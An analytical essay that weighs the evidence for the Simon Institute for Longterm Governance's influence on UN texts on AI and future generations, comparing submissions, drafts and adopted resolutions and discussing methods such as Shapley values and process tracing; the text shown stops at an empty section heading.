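# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's influence at the United Nations: what the evidence shows

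## The institute, UN negotiations and the problem of assigning credit

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) is a think tank in Geneva that works on international cooperation over advanced AI. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021 and named it after Herbert Simon, the Nobel laureate who studied how people decide with limited time and information. They had met as students of international relations in 2014 and a year later set up EA Geneva, a local group of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

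The institute's first subject was global catastrophic risk, which covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other events that could wreck civilisation. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) gave three reasons for choosing the UN over a national capital: similar groups already worked on policy in the United States and Britain, the risks cross borders, and almost every government keeps a diplomatic mission in Geneva. They planned to train officials and bring researchers and diplomats together, and did not plan to make policy recommendations or run campaigns for the foreseeable future. In the discussion under the post, Seifert argued that public attention tends to be hard to control once a campaign has attracted it, and that a new organisation must first earn credibility. But Seifert still expected to do "targeted advocacy" for general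 ideas, such as the claim that governments grossly neglect catastrophic threats.

In its first-year report (2022), the Simon Institute described its role as matchmaking. During a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in November 2021, for example, it hosted a dinner for visiting Oxford researchers and senior diplomats. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000 including staff time, and a grantmaker in the field said they would have paid about $50,000 for it. That figure is a funder's valuation of access, not evidence of a change in the treaty or in a government's position. The institute called its estimates of what would have happened without it "educated guesses" at best.

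In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI, and it has since dropped the rule against making recommendations. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on a site that tracks digital policy, the institute responded to successive versions of a UN text on digital technology in 2024 and proposed designs for two new UN bodies on AI in 2025. It also runs AI courses in English and French for UN missions in New York, briefs missions in Geneva, holds workshops that support negotiators, and privately advises individual policy actors. It had about ten staff in June 2026, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. A month later it was recruiting four specialists, in US AI policy, technical AI governance, biosecurity and international security, according to *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute,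 and LEEP* (2026).

### How a UN text is made

The institute has tried to shape resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly's president appoints co-facilitators, usually two ambassadors, to draft each resolution and lead its negotiation. The work then has five stages.

1. *Consultation.* The UN calls for written submissions and holds open meetings. Outside groups can take part freely here, and many submissions end up online. In late 2024 the UN sent out a questionnaire about two planned bodies: a scientific panel of experts on AI and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss AI governance. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, answered it from a Swedish university, and ECNL (2025), a European organisation, answered from a human rights angle.

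2. *Zero draft.* The co-facilitators circulate a first full text, sometimes after an outline. For the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital technology and AI, the co-facilitators were Sweden and Zambia. They issued a paper of "possible elements" in late February, as Project DISCO reported, and a zero draft by April. An outside group has most to gain before this point, because a clause that is already in the draft tends to survive unless some state objects to it.

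3. *Revisions.* States comment and the co-facilitators rewrite. Outside groups comment as well. The institute wrote a seven-page response to the Compact's zero draft, which Schmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, recommended to readers of an effective altruism forum. When the zero draft on the AI panel came out in March 2025, the business organisation ICC (2025) replied with a table that set its own comments and edits beside the UN's wording, paragraph by paragraph. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, used the same draft as the starting point for a design of their own.

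4. *Closed negotiation.* Delegates go through the text line by line in meetings that outside groups mostly cannot attend and for which the UN publishes no verbatim record. Some states post their statements, and drafts leak. A group with friends among the delegates can still brief them the day before or suggest a compromise by text message. Once the co-facilitators think they have a deal, they often put it under a "silence procedure": the text stands unless a state objects by a set hour.

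5. *Adoption.* The Assembly adopts the text in public, often without a vote, and states may explain their positions for the record. It adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the AI panel and the AI dialogue, on 26 August 2025, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). By this stage outside groups can change nothing.

A researcher can therefore compare the submissions, the successive drafts and the final resolution to find which version first included a clause. Outsiders mostly cannot see who asked for it or who persuaded a reluctant delegation. One commenter on the institute's first-year report had earlier tried and failed to find out how states settled on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

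### Why credit is hard to assign

Groups that follow the same negotiation read the same papers, including one another's. For example, the Simon Institute chose the topic of its written submission to the Compact, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, after analysing other groups' submissions and holding its own consultations. The topic was the large general-purpose AI models on which other products build. This is a sensible way to write a submission, but it means that even if the final text had matched the institute's request, the match would not have shown whether the influence came from the institute or from the people it had read and consulted.

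States seldom help to establish who influenced a text. An ambassador who proposes a sentence presents it as a government's position and has little to gain from revealing that a think tank of ten people drafted it. Officials may also be unable to speak publicly about the institute's work. Stauffer and Seifert wrote in 2021 that they had supporters inside the UN, the EU and the US whose jobs barred any public association with outside organisations. If those supporters mattered, they are the best witnesses to what the institute did.

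The institute has reasons both to publicise its influence and to keep quiet about it. In *Communications Lead*, a job advertisement from around the start of 2026, it sought someone to write grant applications "that tell a story funders want to fund", but also said that much of its work "happens behind closed doors" and called for discretion. A 2025 event page, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, credited it with a good reputation among diplomats for "neutral facilitation". Claiming credit for wording in a resolution could damage that reputation, so the institute's silence about a clause is weak evidence that it had no part in it. Diplomats also have mixed motives. Those who have had free training from the institute lose nothing by praising it, while those who used its wording in negotiations may prefer not to say so.

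In its first-year report, the Simon Institute credited other people with helping to get the concept of existential risk into *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's 2021 report that led to the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future. It named the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff of two other organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. This statement deserves more weight because it cuts against the Simon Institute's own interest.

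### Three groups and one clause: an invented example

Even perfect information would not settle how to divide the credit. Suppose that three hypothetical groups, A, B and C, all ask for the same clause, and the clause goes in. Let *v*(S) be 1 if the clause goes in when only the groups in the set S take part, and 0 if it does not. The counterfactual effect of A is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without A, or *v*(A, B, C) − *v*(B, C).

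If any one of the three groups would have been enough, B and C would have got the clause without A. A's effect is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true of B and C, even though there would be no clause if none of them had acted. If the clause needed all three, each group's effect is 1 − 0 = 1, and each can truthfully claim a whole clause in its annual report.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, removes the double counting. A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the groups join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Three groups can join in six orders. If any one group is enough to secure the clause, the first to join gets all the credit, and each group is first in two of the six orders. If all three are needed, the last to join gets all the credit, and each group is last in two orders. Each group therefore gets one third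 of the credit in both cases.

That answer depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose the co-facilitators are included and no clause goes in without them. If only one group is needed besides them, A makes the difference only when the co-facilitators come first and A comes second. That happens in two of the 24 possible orders, so A's share falls to one twelfth, and the co-facilitators get three quarters. If the clause needs everyone, each of the four gets a quarter. Including the states that could have blocked the clause shrinks the shares again.

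A funder who wants to know whether a grant changed anything needs the counterfactual effect, while the Shapley value is a rule for sharing out a joint result fairly. Both require *v*, a list of what would have happened under every combination of participants, and nobody has that list for a real UN negotiation. The example still helps guard against loose wording, because "we got the clause in" may be equally true of three groups.

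### Tests of influence

Evaluators who face this problem often ask only whether a programme contributed to a result. John Mayne, a Canadian specialist in public-sector evaluation, developed contribution analysis for programmes that work alongside many other causes. The evaluator writes down how the activity should lead to the result, checks that the activity took place, looks for evidence at each step, and examines what else could explain the result. If the account holds up, the evaluator may conclude that the programme plausibly contributed, though not necessarily as the sole or decisive cause.

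Political scientists have studied the same problem in environmental treaty talks. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, held that a non-governmental organisation (NGO) has influence when it intentionally transmits information that alters what negotiators do. They made the definition strict because earlier studies had often confused influence with access, activities or resources, a problem Andresen and Gulbrandsen also noted. Formal access can also be a poor guide to influence because NGOs may find ways around restrictions. Greenspan (2005), summarising the 2001 article in *April 5 Reaction Paper*, listed some of the ways NGOs got round limits on their participation: friendships with delegates, phone calls into the room, and searches of bins and copy machines for discarded drafts.

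In their later book, Betsill and Corell (2008), in *NGO diplomacy*, set out five indicators. Three concern the negotiation and two concern its result.

| Indicator | What the researcher asks |
|---|---|
| Issue framing | Did NGOs change how negotiators understood the problem? |
| Agenda setting | Did NGOs get an item onto the agenda, or keep one off? |
| Positions of key actors | Did an important state change its position because of NGOs? |
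| Outcome, procedural | Does the agreement give NGOs a role in later work? |
| Outcome, substantive | Does the agreement contain what NGOs wanted done? |

The researcher uses the answers to assign one of three levels of influence. Influence is low if NGOs took part but affected neither the negotiation nor the result, moderate if they shaped the negotiation but not the result, and high if they shaped the negotiation and the researcher can link their efforts to the result. In *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Corell and Betsill (2001) applied their framework to two treaties and found that NGOs had more influence on the Desertification Convention than on the Kyoto Protocol. A high rating requires a causal link but doesn't measure the size of the effect, so NGOs could earn it by influencing one minor paragraph. The framework also rates NGOs as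 a group, so identifying the influence of one think tank among dozens takes further evidence.

Process tracing is one way to weigh that evidence. The researcher follows a suspected chain of causes through documents and interviews, and asks how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim of influence were true than if it were false. Some evidence serves as a "hoop test", which a true claim must pass but many false claims also pass. Other evidence is closer to a "smoking gun", which is rare even when the claim is true but hard to explain when it is false.

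Timing can rule out the claim that the institute originated a clause in a UN text, but cannot prove it. If the clause was already in a draft before the institute proposed it, the institute did not originate it, though it may have helped to defend it. Rietig (2015), who studied climate conferences, found that the influence of NGO lobbyists depends partly on how early they act and on whether they gain insider status with government delegations. Those who remain outsiders usually have little influence. Advocacy NGOs had most influence when they mobilised public pressure through the media, a route that the institute ruled out at its founding.

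Access to the drafters is another hoop. A workshop attended by the right delegates shows that influence was possible and nothing more.

Shared wording can be much stronger evidence if it is distinctive, such as an odd phrase, an unusual number or a specific mechanism that only one group had proposed. The zero draft on the AI panel called for "multidisciplinary, independent and evidence-based scientific assessments", but almost any submission on the subject might contain those words, so a match on them is almost no evidence.

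Confirmation by insiders can be even stronger evidence, depending on who gives it. A co-facilitator who identifies the paragraph and recalls where it came from provides real evidence, while a delegate's thanks for a helpful briefing confirm only that the briefing took place and was welcome.

Every positive finding then has to be checked against other explanations. Another group may have made the same request, a state may have held the position for years, or UN staff may have had their own plan. The AI panel and AI dialogue have an obvious alternative explanation, since the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had recommended both, as AEI pointed out. Their existence is therefore little evidence of the institute's influence, and any such evidence would have to come from the details of their design.

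## The Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact

In September 2021, a few months after the institute's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a list of 69 proposals for the UN and its members. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations* (finm and ab, 2021), by two members of an effective altruism forum, pointed out that the report used the terms "existential risk" and "long-termism" and proposed institutions to represent people not yet born.

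According to the Simon Institute, Toby Ord and the others it credited with this language had personal contacts in Guterres's office. It says they helped to introduce the concepts of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse) and "intergenerational global public goods" (benefits, such as a stable climate, that people everywhere share for generations and that no single government has enough reason to pay for). There is some outside support for Ord's part. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a paper commissioned for *Our Common Agenda*, thanks Ord in its acknowledgements for time and expertise. This shows that he was consulted, but not that either concept came from that conversation.

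In the same first-year report, the institute wrote that the Secretary-General's office had since "solicited" its help in developing the agenda, and that organisations working on the agenda had initiated contact with it. Both statements rest on the institute's word. Officials can make such requests by email or in conversation, so a public record would be surprising. One commenter asked what the institute's "mandate" involved.

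The Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (July 2022) lists a UN contact for each of five processes, including Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, for the Global Digital Compact. Some of these relationships had barely begun, and a meeting with Gill was still on the to-do list. The firmest link was with the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, where Stauffer was a research fellow, but even there a contract was still among the planned outputs. The institute later worked with UN bodies. Digital Watch credits it with a UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, and with another written jointly with the UN's disaster risk office. Those reports confirm a working relationship with part of the UN, but not an invitation from Guterres's office.

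The plan, written before the outcome was known, also records what the institute wanted. Its first specific aim was to stop states from diluting the language on existential risk and future generations. It wanted "transformative AI safety" in the Compact, and a Declaration on Future Generations that covered catastrophic risks and people born after 2100. It gave both texts a "low to medium" share of its resources and intended to focus mainly on an advisory board on multilateralism and a planned UN report on global risks.

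The institute recognised that all of this depended on governments and that no country had yet championed the agenda. In its plan, the column headed "Foster diplomatic support" is marked "TBD" for all five processes.

### The 2023 submission

The Simon Institute wrote its submission to the Compact in early 2023, more than a year before the first draft. Over the previous six months it had held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, diplomats, companies, international officials and civil society groups, which led to a focus on AI governance. After reading the submissions filed by 31 January, it aimed to write a "maximally complementary" one and chose to fill a gap on foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

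Its argument was that developers "grow" these models more than they design them. Adding computing power gives a model new abilities, but nobody can predict which ones, and the engineers cannot explain how it reaches its conclusions. The institute traced present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the future danger of losing control over AI, to the same two causes: developers are not accountable, and the tools for interpreting models are poor. People worried about either kind of harm could therefore support the same remedies. The institute asked for four:

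1. The UN should build up its own expertise. It could pay for specialists from poorer countries to visit AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, hire forecasters of AI progress, and add citizens' assemblies to an expert board.
2. Governments should agree on independent audits of advanced AI and coordinate the auditors through an international forum. The model was the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency, where nuclear regulators meet.
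3. States and companies should share reports of AI incidents publicly, in a common format, and workers on advanced AI should have whistleblowing rights.
4. Standards bodies should develop safety standards that are interoperable, meaning that they work together without being identical.

The submission also called for investment in interpretability research and for attention to AI risks in development planning.

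This document is useful to an evaluator because it is early enough that the institute could have originated a clause, and because two of its requests are unusual. If the Compact had set up a forum for AI auditors on the nuclear model, or named foundation models, the institute would have had a strong claim to some of the credit.

### From the zero draft to the adopted Compact

Neither idea is in the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), which the co-facilitators circulated on 1 April. Its section on AI includes standards, training and a fund for AI and emerging technologies with a target of $100 million at launch, but has nothing on foundation models, audits of AI systems, incident reports or whistleblowers.

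In its response, the institute praised the draft for going beyond vague principles and for building on existing institutions. According to Schmidt's summary, it also found four shortcomings. The co-facilitators had treated AI as a single technology, when distinguishing narrow from advanced systems would let states control the dangerous ones and share the benefits of the rest. They had also set no "red lines", or thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable, had not acknowledged the Global South's contribution to the AI supply chain, and had not settled where and how governments would make decisions about AI.

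Delegations discussed the draft on 2 and 3 May, and the first revision followed on 15 May. In a cover letter (United Nations, 2024), the co-facilitators wrote that the revision drew on oral and written inputs from "Member States and observers". At the General Assembly, observers are mostly intergovernmental organisations and a few non-member states, not think tanks. So if the institute's response had any effect at this stage, it was probably through a government that adopted one of its points.

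The table compares the institute's requests with the first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) and the text that the Assembly adopted in September. The last column gives other sources of the same ideas. The most important is the UN's own advisory body on AI, whose interim report of December 2023 listed common standards, help for developing countries and incident reporting among the tasks of global AI governance.

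| Institute's request | Zero draft, April | First revision, May | Adopted text, September | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for foundation models | AI should be "accountable"; foundation models absent | Foundation models absent from AI section | Accountability of AI systems in general; foundation models absent | Apparently few in early 2023 |
| AI audits, incident sharing, whistleblowing rights | Absent | Absent from AI section | Absent | UN advisory body, for incident reporting |
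| Interoperable safety standards | "Harmonization" of AI standards | AI standards, to reinforce "interoperable governance approaches" | Interoperable AI standards | UN advisory body |
| AI expertise for poorer countries | Training, computing and data partnerships | Much the same | Much the same, with access to open models | UN advisory body |
| Narrow and advanced AI treated separately; red lines | Absent | Absent | Absent | Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, for red lines |

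The adopted Compact does not name foundation models. The institute's most distinctive requests failed, and its two most common ones fared best.

The change in the wording on standards is the best evidence of some influence. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators asked standards bodies to harmonise AI standards. The institute had argued a year earlier that standards "need not be uniform" as long as they were interoperable, and states eventually agreed on "interoperable". But the zero draft already used that word several times for AI governance as a whole, so a delegate could have applied it to standards without outside help. Other groups also favoured interoperability. The IGF Policy Network on AI, part of the UN's yearly forum on internet governance, wrote to the co-facilitators to welcome the passages on it in the third revision.

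The focus on AI is even weaker evidence of the institute's influence. By July, in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the fifth objective had narrowed from "emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" to AI alone. This matched what the institute's workshops had recommended. But Guterres had listed AI regulation as a possible subject for the Compact in 2021, and ChatGPT had since drawn foreign ministries' attention to AI.

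The institute was also competing with people who had much better access. Devex's *Who will control the internet* reported that the advisory body, whose 39 members included Gill, circulated a draft of its final report as the talks neared their end. An unnamed observer told Devex that Gill had released the draft to key players to influence the negotiations. Hundreds of others, including China and Microsoft, had also sent in contributions.

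States meanwhile weakened some of what the co-facilitators had proposed. The zero draft provided for a high-level review every two years, while the first revision scheduled only one. The second revision softened some language and strengthened some, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). For example, it delayed the start of talks on data governance. The $100 million fund became a request that the Secretary-General develop options for voluntary financing. Red lines and compulsory audits had little chance in such a negotiation, whoever proposed them, so their absence is weak evidence about the quality of the institute's work.

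Apart from the commitment to an AI panel and dialogue, the Compact shows at most that the institute took part early and asked for some things that many others also wanted, which is low influence on Betsill and Corell's scale. That rating could still change if a delegate reported using the institute's private advice.

The institute planned in 2022 to involve other research groups in its submission and to coordinate any submissions they made themselves. If it did so, it might have helped shape their requests. A similar request from one of those groups would then not be a fully independent explanation for a clause, and would count less against the institute's influence.

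### Future generations and catastrophic risk

The institute's requests on future generations are harder to separate from those of others. Future of Climate Cooperation coordinated a joint contribution to the zero draft of the Pact, and Malou Estier signed it for the institute. The other endorsers included people from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Uppsala University, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the International Chamber of Commerce and the United Nations Foundation's fellowship for young leaders.

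The group made eight requests. Four of them can be compared fairly directly with the adopted texts.

The first was a definition of future generations. The group wanted states to distinguish them from young people, because UN documents often treat the two together even though young people, unlike future generations, can speak at meetings. It proposed describing future generations as those "that do not yet exist but will exist and who will inherit the Earth". The adopted Declaration describes them in almost the same way, as generations that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. In the Pact, states recognised children and youth as a distinct group.

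This is the closest match between any request with the institute's name on it and an adopted text. The group took the phrase, with acknowledgement, from the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which legal experts had adopted in 2023. That weakens the match as evidence of influence, because anyone who had read the Principles could have suggested the phrase. The group also asked states to acknowledge the Principles by name, but they did not.

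The second request was for a special envoy for future generations and a permanent forum. In the Declaration, states only noted the Secretary-General's proposal for an envoy. They agreed to one high-level meeting on future generations, during the Assembly's 2028–29 session, instead of a forum. The timing also rules out the institute as the source of the envoy idea, which was in *Our Common Agenda* before the institute began to work on it.

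Third, the group wanted more capacity for foresight, the systematic study of possible futures, and a UN report on future generations every five years. States endorsed foresight in general terms. They had heard the same request from others, including the School of International Futures, a British non-profit that promotes foresight in government.

In its fourth request, on national institutions, the group suggested an ombudsperson, reserved seats in parliament and a right to sue on behalf of people not yet born. The Declaration includes none of these.

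Several groups could claim a part in the result. Our Future Agenda, a United Nations Foundation programme, says on its web page *Summit of the Future* that it provided "guidance and research" to the co-facilitators. If that is accurate, the programme had the access that an outside group needs at the drafting stage. The Foundation's fellows had also endorsed the joint contribution, so the institute's ideas may have reached the drafters through the Foundation, though the Foundation may have needed no help from the institute. UNU-CPR, the UN University centre where Stauffer was a fellow, also reported in *Contributing to the Summit of the Future* that it had developed and promoted solutions for member states to adopt.

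Catastrophic risk was the institute's founding subject and a stated goal for the Declaration, yet the joint contribution contains neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". The closest passage is about "unforeseen global shocks" and risks from emerging technologies. The institute may have raised the subject elsewhere, or its partners may have preferred milder language. The institute had noted in its first-year report that talk of existential risk often puts officials off.

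The Pact still kept the language, with heads of state declaring near the start that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". This is what the institute had hoped for in 2022, when its first aim was to keep such language from being diluted. But it is nearly impossible to verify from drafts whether anyone's efforts preserved a phrase, because a phrase that stays in looks the same whether somebody fought for it or nobody objected. Before leaders gathered in New York, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders also urged them to confront such dangers in an open letter, *Long view leadership on existential threats*.

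The documents support a slightly stronger claim of influence on the Pact and the Declaration than on the Compact. The institute belonged to a coalition that asked for a particular definition, and states adopted a very similar one, so the coalition plausibly contributed. The texts provide no way to separate the institute's part from that of its partners, or the coalition's part from that of the lawyers who wrote the Maastricht Principles.

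### After the Summit

The institute could fill some of these gaps. In its first-year report, it promised to publish an evaluation of its engagement after the Summit, which the UN later postponed from September 2023 to September 2024. It also promised a more systematic assessment of its impact for the third quarter of 2022, and its plan for *Our Common Agenda* listed an "impact and cost evaluation" as an internal task. It is unclear whether the institute ever published the post-Summit evaluation. Digital Watch's profile covers the institute's part in the Compact negotiations but cites no evaluation of it. The institute had narrowed its work to AI in the meantime, which may have made a review of the whole Summit seem less urgent. A dated list of the wording it offered to delegations would still be more useful than any comparison of public drafts.

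Even proven influence on these texts would matter only as much as the texts themselves. The Global Governance Innovation Network's *Concept Note on the Pact Innovation Forum* (2025) counted 56 actions and 361 commitments in the Pact and its two annexes. With so many, a government can easily endorse a commitment and then ignore it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, welcomed the Compact in *Global Digital Compact* (2025) as the first comprehensive multilateral agreement on digital governance. But it found "considerable confusion" about how the Compact fitted with existing UN processes, and thought it too early to judge the effects. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2025) wrote that the difficult work of turning aspirations into action was only beginning.

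Later assessments have been no more definite. IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on UN negotiations, summarised the findings of civil society groups that followed the Pact's first year, writing in 2025 that they wanted it to "move beyond symbolism". *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026), published by Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, describes the Pact as mainly a reaffirmation of multilateralism and the Compact as the more important document. The Compact has at least produced two new bodies, the AI panel and the AI dialogue. Governments will not formally review the Pact as a whole until September 2028.

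## The UN's AI panel and AI dialogue

Others had proposed a scientific panel on AI before the institute took up the idea. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess published research and governments approve a summary. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined a similar Commission on Frontier AI. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman also called for an "independent, expert-led body" to tell governments what AI can do and what is coming.

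The proposal reached the UN through the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres appointed in 2023. Its final report, which recommended both bodies, came out in September 2024, according to AEI. By then the panel had been in drafts of the Global Digital Compact for five months. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, commented on it in notes on the April zero draft. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel traces it to the Compact and the advisory body.

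The proposal for a scientific panel did not come from the Simon Institute's public submissions. Its 2023 submission to the Compact did not propose one. The institute also took part in a joint submission, the Future of Life Institute's *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence*, for which 41 people from 25 organisations ranked principles and commitments on AI through a survey and a vote. With so many participants, it is hard to tell from the result what any one of them wanted.

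The zero draft already included the panel when the institute responded to it in April 2024. According to Schmidt, the institute welcomed the draft's four new bodies and mechanisms. The AI dialogue doesn't settle the institute's question of where governments would make decisions about AI, because governments meet there to talk and cannot bind one another.

In August 2024 Seifert and Stauffer put their names to a more specific position in a joint paper on how the UN, national AI safety institutes and groups of scientists could reach agreement on AI's risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The paper came out of discussions that Carnegie had convened with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They and their co-authors urged the UN to produce reports with deep involvement from member states. People who sign a joint paper rarely agree with every line of it, but an evaluator can compare this position with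 the outcome.

### The negotiation of 2025

In the Compact, states agreed to create the panel and the dialogue but left the details for later talks. The Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead those talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

The institute made the panel its priority. In the notice for a 2025 event in San Francisco, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, it wrote that until September it was "focused on establishing" a panel that could quickly build consensus on new capabilities and risks and had "buy-in from both the US and China". According to a Digital Watch profile, it produced a report on "structural considerations" for the panel and the dialogue, in addition to its recommendations and negotiation workshops. The profile doesn't specify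 which structures the institute favoured or which delegations attended the workshops. It is written largely from the institute's point of view, including what the institute "believes", so it adds little independent confirmation.

Outside groups had only a short time to take part publicly. According to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, they could file submissions from 1 to 21 February, attend a consultation on 18 February and join an information session on 2 April. Between April and the end of May, delegates went through the zero draft five times and the first revision three times. It is unclear whether the institute filed a submission. Its workshops and private advice could have continued throughout, and they probably mattered more than the public channels because the institute relies on personal contacts.

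On 28 February the co-facilitators issued an "elements paper", an outline of what the resolution might contain. In their cover letter (United Nations (2025)), they described it as a synthesis of the "main points of convergence" in the statements and written contributions they had received. This method favours requests that many groups share and tends to drop those that only one group makes. The co-facilitators therefore left out most of the distinctive clauses that would have helped an evaluator trace one group's influence.

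At the end of the talks, the two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated a fourth revision on 17 July and gave states until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August. Mishra and Manger (2025), who reported the adoption in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, considered it a substantive step at a time when governments agreed on little.

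### How the design changed

The zero draft of 19 March 2025 split the panel into an expert committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, and an advisory committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In the final resolution, states replaced both committees with a single panel of 40 experts.

The table compares these two texts with two outside proposals, one from the Oxford group of Morse, Trager and Lall and one from the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. The Umeå lab wrote its proposal before the zero draft, and the Oxford group revised its own afterwards.

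| Design choice | Umeå lab, February | Zero draft, March | Oxford group, April | Resolution 79/325, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 35–50 experts | 20 experts and 40 advisers | 15–20 experts, a council of 40 states and four working groups | 40 experts |
| Selection | Self-nomination and nomination by states and scientific bodies, under an ethics committee | Secretary-General appoints experts; Assembly elects advisers | UN office screens applicants; council of states approves them | Open call; Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints |
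| Governments' power over reports | None proposed | None specified; advisers serve in a personal capacity | Council approves reports and can amend them by a two-thirds vote | No approval role |
| Reports | Yearly, with rapid briefings when needed | Yearly, with other "timely" outputs | Yearly, with six-monthly reports from working groups | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| Link to the AI dialogue | Reports feed into its discussions | Panel presents its findings there | Yearly report timed to match it | Panel presents its yearly report there |

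Morse and colleagues wanted to give governments enough control to take the panel seriously without letting them block it. They proposed a council of states that could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, though any state could add a dissenting footnote. They argued that the IPCC's consensus rule would be too slow for a yearly report on a fast-moving technology. The experts could have no current ties to governments or companies, but each working group could include up to three people with links to industry. States adopted neither the council nor the voting rule.

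The submission from Dignum and colleagues at Umeå matches the resolution much better. They had asked for a single body of 35 to 50 experts, an annual report and a direct link to the dialogue, and states agreed to all three. But this is weak evidence that they influenced the text, just as it would be weak evidence of the institute's influence if the institute had made the same requests. The zero draft already proposed a 40-member advisory committee, and the UN's own advisory body had 39 members. States ignored the lab's more unusual requests, such as that the panel act as an "AI Accountability Board" and resolve disputes over algorithmic discrimination and privacy.

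Agreement on the annual report was so broad that nobody can sensibly divide the credit for it. As in the invented example of three groups and one clause, any one request may have been enough, and the co-facilitators might have chosen an annual report without prompting. The same problem applies to the panel's link with the dialogue.

More groups took sides on how to choose the members and how to protect their independence:

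- ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), organised by a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, criticised the two-committee structure as unclear. The signatories wanted stronger safeguards against capture by companies or states, and continuing disclosure of members' interests.
- The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wanted to bar members with industry backing, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*.
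- Global Partners Digital (2025), a British human rights organisation, welcomed a proposal in the first revision for an independent committee to help oversee the selection of members. It called the second revision "a clear regression".

The change to a single panel may have suited critics of the two-committee structure, but it went against supporters of an independent selection committee. The institute may have argued for either position. To claim a part in the change, it would need to show that it recommended a single panel before the first revision of 15 May and that a delegation or co-facilitator took up the advice.

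The groups were also connected. Stauffer co-wrote the paper *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues) with all three members of the Oxford group and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now co-chairs the AI panel. Some of the institute's ideas may therefore have reached delegates under Oxford's name, and it is just as possible that some of Oxford's reached them under the institute's.

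### What a negotiator remembers

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* is an insider's account by Tony Oweke. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

According to Oweke, the main dispute was about the panel's independence from governments. The developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. The richer countries "fervently opposed" any opening for government influence. Both sides agreed much more easily that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

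Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies. Several agencies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for shrinking donations, and Oweke writes that some lobbied governments to take positions that would strengthen their own mandates at the expense of other agencies'. Member states refused to let the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the panel's secretariat, and turned instead to a working group drawn from many agencies. They could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so they adopted what Oweke calls "a vague resolution out of political expediency" and left the panel to write its own procedures.

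This offers a plausible explanation for the largest change in the text, the removal of an advisory committee elected by the General Assembly. The committee could have become the kind of government channel that rich countries opposed, so its removal can be explained without a think tank's influence. The founders' joint 2024 paper was also closer to the losing side on this question, since it argued for deep involvement by member states. Governments kept the power to appoint the experts, through the Assembly, but did not gain the power to review their reports. If the institute still held the 2024 position during the talks, it mostly failed to get its way. The 2025 report on structure should show any change in that position.

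Oweke discusses who lobbied governments, but names only UN entities and mentions no think tank. This is slight evidence against a large role for any outside group, although the article's subject is the balance between science and politics, and a delegate from another bloc might remember the talks differently. The vagueness of the negotiated text also weakens the institute's case, because the text contains few specific mechanisms that anyone could have invented.

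### The first year

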